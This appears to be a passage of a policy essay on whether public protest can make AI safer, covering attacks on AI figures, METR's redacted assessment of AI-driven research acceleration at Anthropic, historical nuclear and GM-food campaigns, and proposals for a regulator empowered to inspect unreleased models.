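Extremists could discredit a movement too. In spring 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and within days two other people shot at his door. An Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS", according to jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots*. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that one suspect had posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum, and that PauseAI "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all violence. Leicht notes that radical activists can sometimes help moderates by making them look reasonable, but only if people can tell the two apart. The public may not distinguish a protest group from a research institute if both describe their cause as AI safety.

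Public pressure may also hold back the wrong companies. Meta and OpenAI often gave way faster than xAI did over Grok. Campaigns that rely on embarrassment will most affect companies that are easily embarrassed, which could let the others catch up. The ChatGPT boycott is a partial counterexample because it sent customers to Anthropic, an obvious alternative. But campaigners who want every developer to stop have no competitor to recommend, so they need a law or a treaty.

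Leicht suggests narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as workers, artists or the young, instead of one large movement. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that has had some success campaigning for laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder to take over, and politicians find them easier to believe. They resemble SAG-AFTRA, which knew exactly what it wanted from OpenAI and Meta. But no group has a special interest in unreleased models the way actors do in their faces, so the largest risks could end up with no one campaigning about them.

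### Research that outsiders cannot see

Protest works best on things people can see, but some of the most serious risks may come from models that a company has not released or uses only for its own research. The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, showed how little outsiders learn about such work when it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on matters such as test scores, computing and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They accepted no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free.

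METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it said a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If AI helps to build better AI, which then helps even more, people have less and less time to find the faults in one model before the next arrives. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation would have AI improving itself without human help in less than a year, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet obstacles.

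Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate safety reason, since publishing a faster research method could speed up the whole industry. But a company that only cared about keeping its lead would want the same redactions, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

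METR could at least say that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. If METR had not had the right to disclose these things, readers might not have known that anything was missing.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

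Outsiders could not have objected to that in August because they did not have the private report. By contrast, when Meta let strangers make pictures of Instagram users, anyone could try the feature and post the result. A boycott could still affect secret research by reducing its funding, but the company would have to lose far more customers than ChatGPT appears to have lost over the Pentagon contract.

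Protest against releases could make the problem worse. A company that expects protests whenever it launches a powerful model may keep the next one for its own staff. Leicht warns that campaigners might mistake this for a victory when it can be counterproductive. The public would know less about the model, and the company could still use it to build another.

Employees are the main exception, because they can see unreleased models and can leave if they object to how the company uses them. But they may have signed confidentiality agreements, and many own shares that would lose value in a scandal.

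### Nuclear power and genetically modified food

Protesters have sometimes stopped a technology almost completely. In 1978 Austrians voted narrowly against opening a completed nuclear power station, and it never produced nuclear power. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023 after decades of protest. American utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, though rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity demand were also important reasons.

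With fewer reactors, countries burned more coal and gas than they otherwise would have. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mainly through air pollution, even counting the major nuclear accidents. Those deaths attracted much less attention than the accident at Three Mile Island.

Nuclear power became safer mainly because regulators and engineers changed how reactors were built and run. After Three Mile Island, the American regulator demanded better training and control rooms, and the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Public alarm helped make these changes urgent. A commenter at Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, praises the safety engineering, including the containment structures that helped prevent casualties at Three Mile Island, but blames the harm on an approval system that gave regulators no incentive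 to weigh a reactor's benefits against its costs.

Opponents of genetically modified food had similar success in Europe. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2004 the seed company Monsanto shelved a modified wheat in North America, partly because farmers feared foreign buyers would refuse it. But farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina kept planting other modified crops, and Europe imported large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

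The backlash against genetically modified food brought no clear gain in safety. In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed the evidence and found no sign that the modified foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. European shoppers did gain labels, which gave them more choice. But opposition, slow approvals and technical setbacks delayed golden rice, which scientists had designed to reduce vitamin A deficiency in poor countries.

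These histories are a reason not to treat every cancelled project as a gain in safety, but they do not settle what people should do about AI. Critics of the food protests can point to benefits that people lost and a danger that never appeared. But if advanced AI could kill everyone, even a delay that sacrificed large benefits might be worthwhile.

AI would also be harder to stop than nuclear power. A reactor stays in one place, and blocking its construction prevents a meltdown there. Neighbours can also see and block a data centre, but researchers can continue their work in another one, and anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. In this respect AI is closer to genetically modified crops, which other countries kept growing. American protesters could stop American companies and still face the same danger from a developer in China, unless the two governments agreed on limits.

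### Turning anger into lasting rules

Nuclear regulators could improve reactors because they had the right to enter them. For AI, companies would first have to disclose more about unreleased models and how their own staff use them. The redactions at Anthropic show why full publication might be unwise. A company could instead show all its evidence to a government agency or to outside experts who must keep technical secrets, and these reviewers would publish their conclusions. METR's arrangement was close to this, except that Anthropic decided what to redact. An official with no stake in the company could make that decision. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help if the company hid something from the official.

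Independent testing is still mostly voluntary, so a company can usually stop inviting evaluators, perhaps just when its models become more worrying. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but not xAI, as companies with which it has tried out risk assessments. Evaluators also need enough staff to keep up with companies that employ thousands of people, and METR had the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff at Anthropic.

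For public pressure to work as a safety lever, protesters would have to agree on what they want. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, eight in ten American voters favoured developing AI carefully, but they disagreed about who should oversee it. Twenty-eight percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. A politician can satisfy a general demand for safe AI with almost any bill. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht warns that public interest can fizzle out if it isn't tied to popular policies.

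A specific demand need not go out of date as quickly as Leicht fears. Campaigners could ask for a regulator with the power to inspect unreleased models and block dangerous ones. Its staff, rather than the campaigners, could set the technical thresholds and revise them as the technology changed. People could check whether Congress had created the regulator and given it those powers, even though they can't observe the risk of a catastrophe directly.

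Such rules would have to be law to bind a company that does not mind being unpopular. A law also reduces companies' fear of losing to a less careful rival, at least within one country. Meta and X could have reversed their concessions once reporters lost interest, but a company can't quietly withdraw from a statute. It can still lobby to weaken one, and an inspector who can't afford to hire people who understand the models would have to take the company's word for what the models can do.
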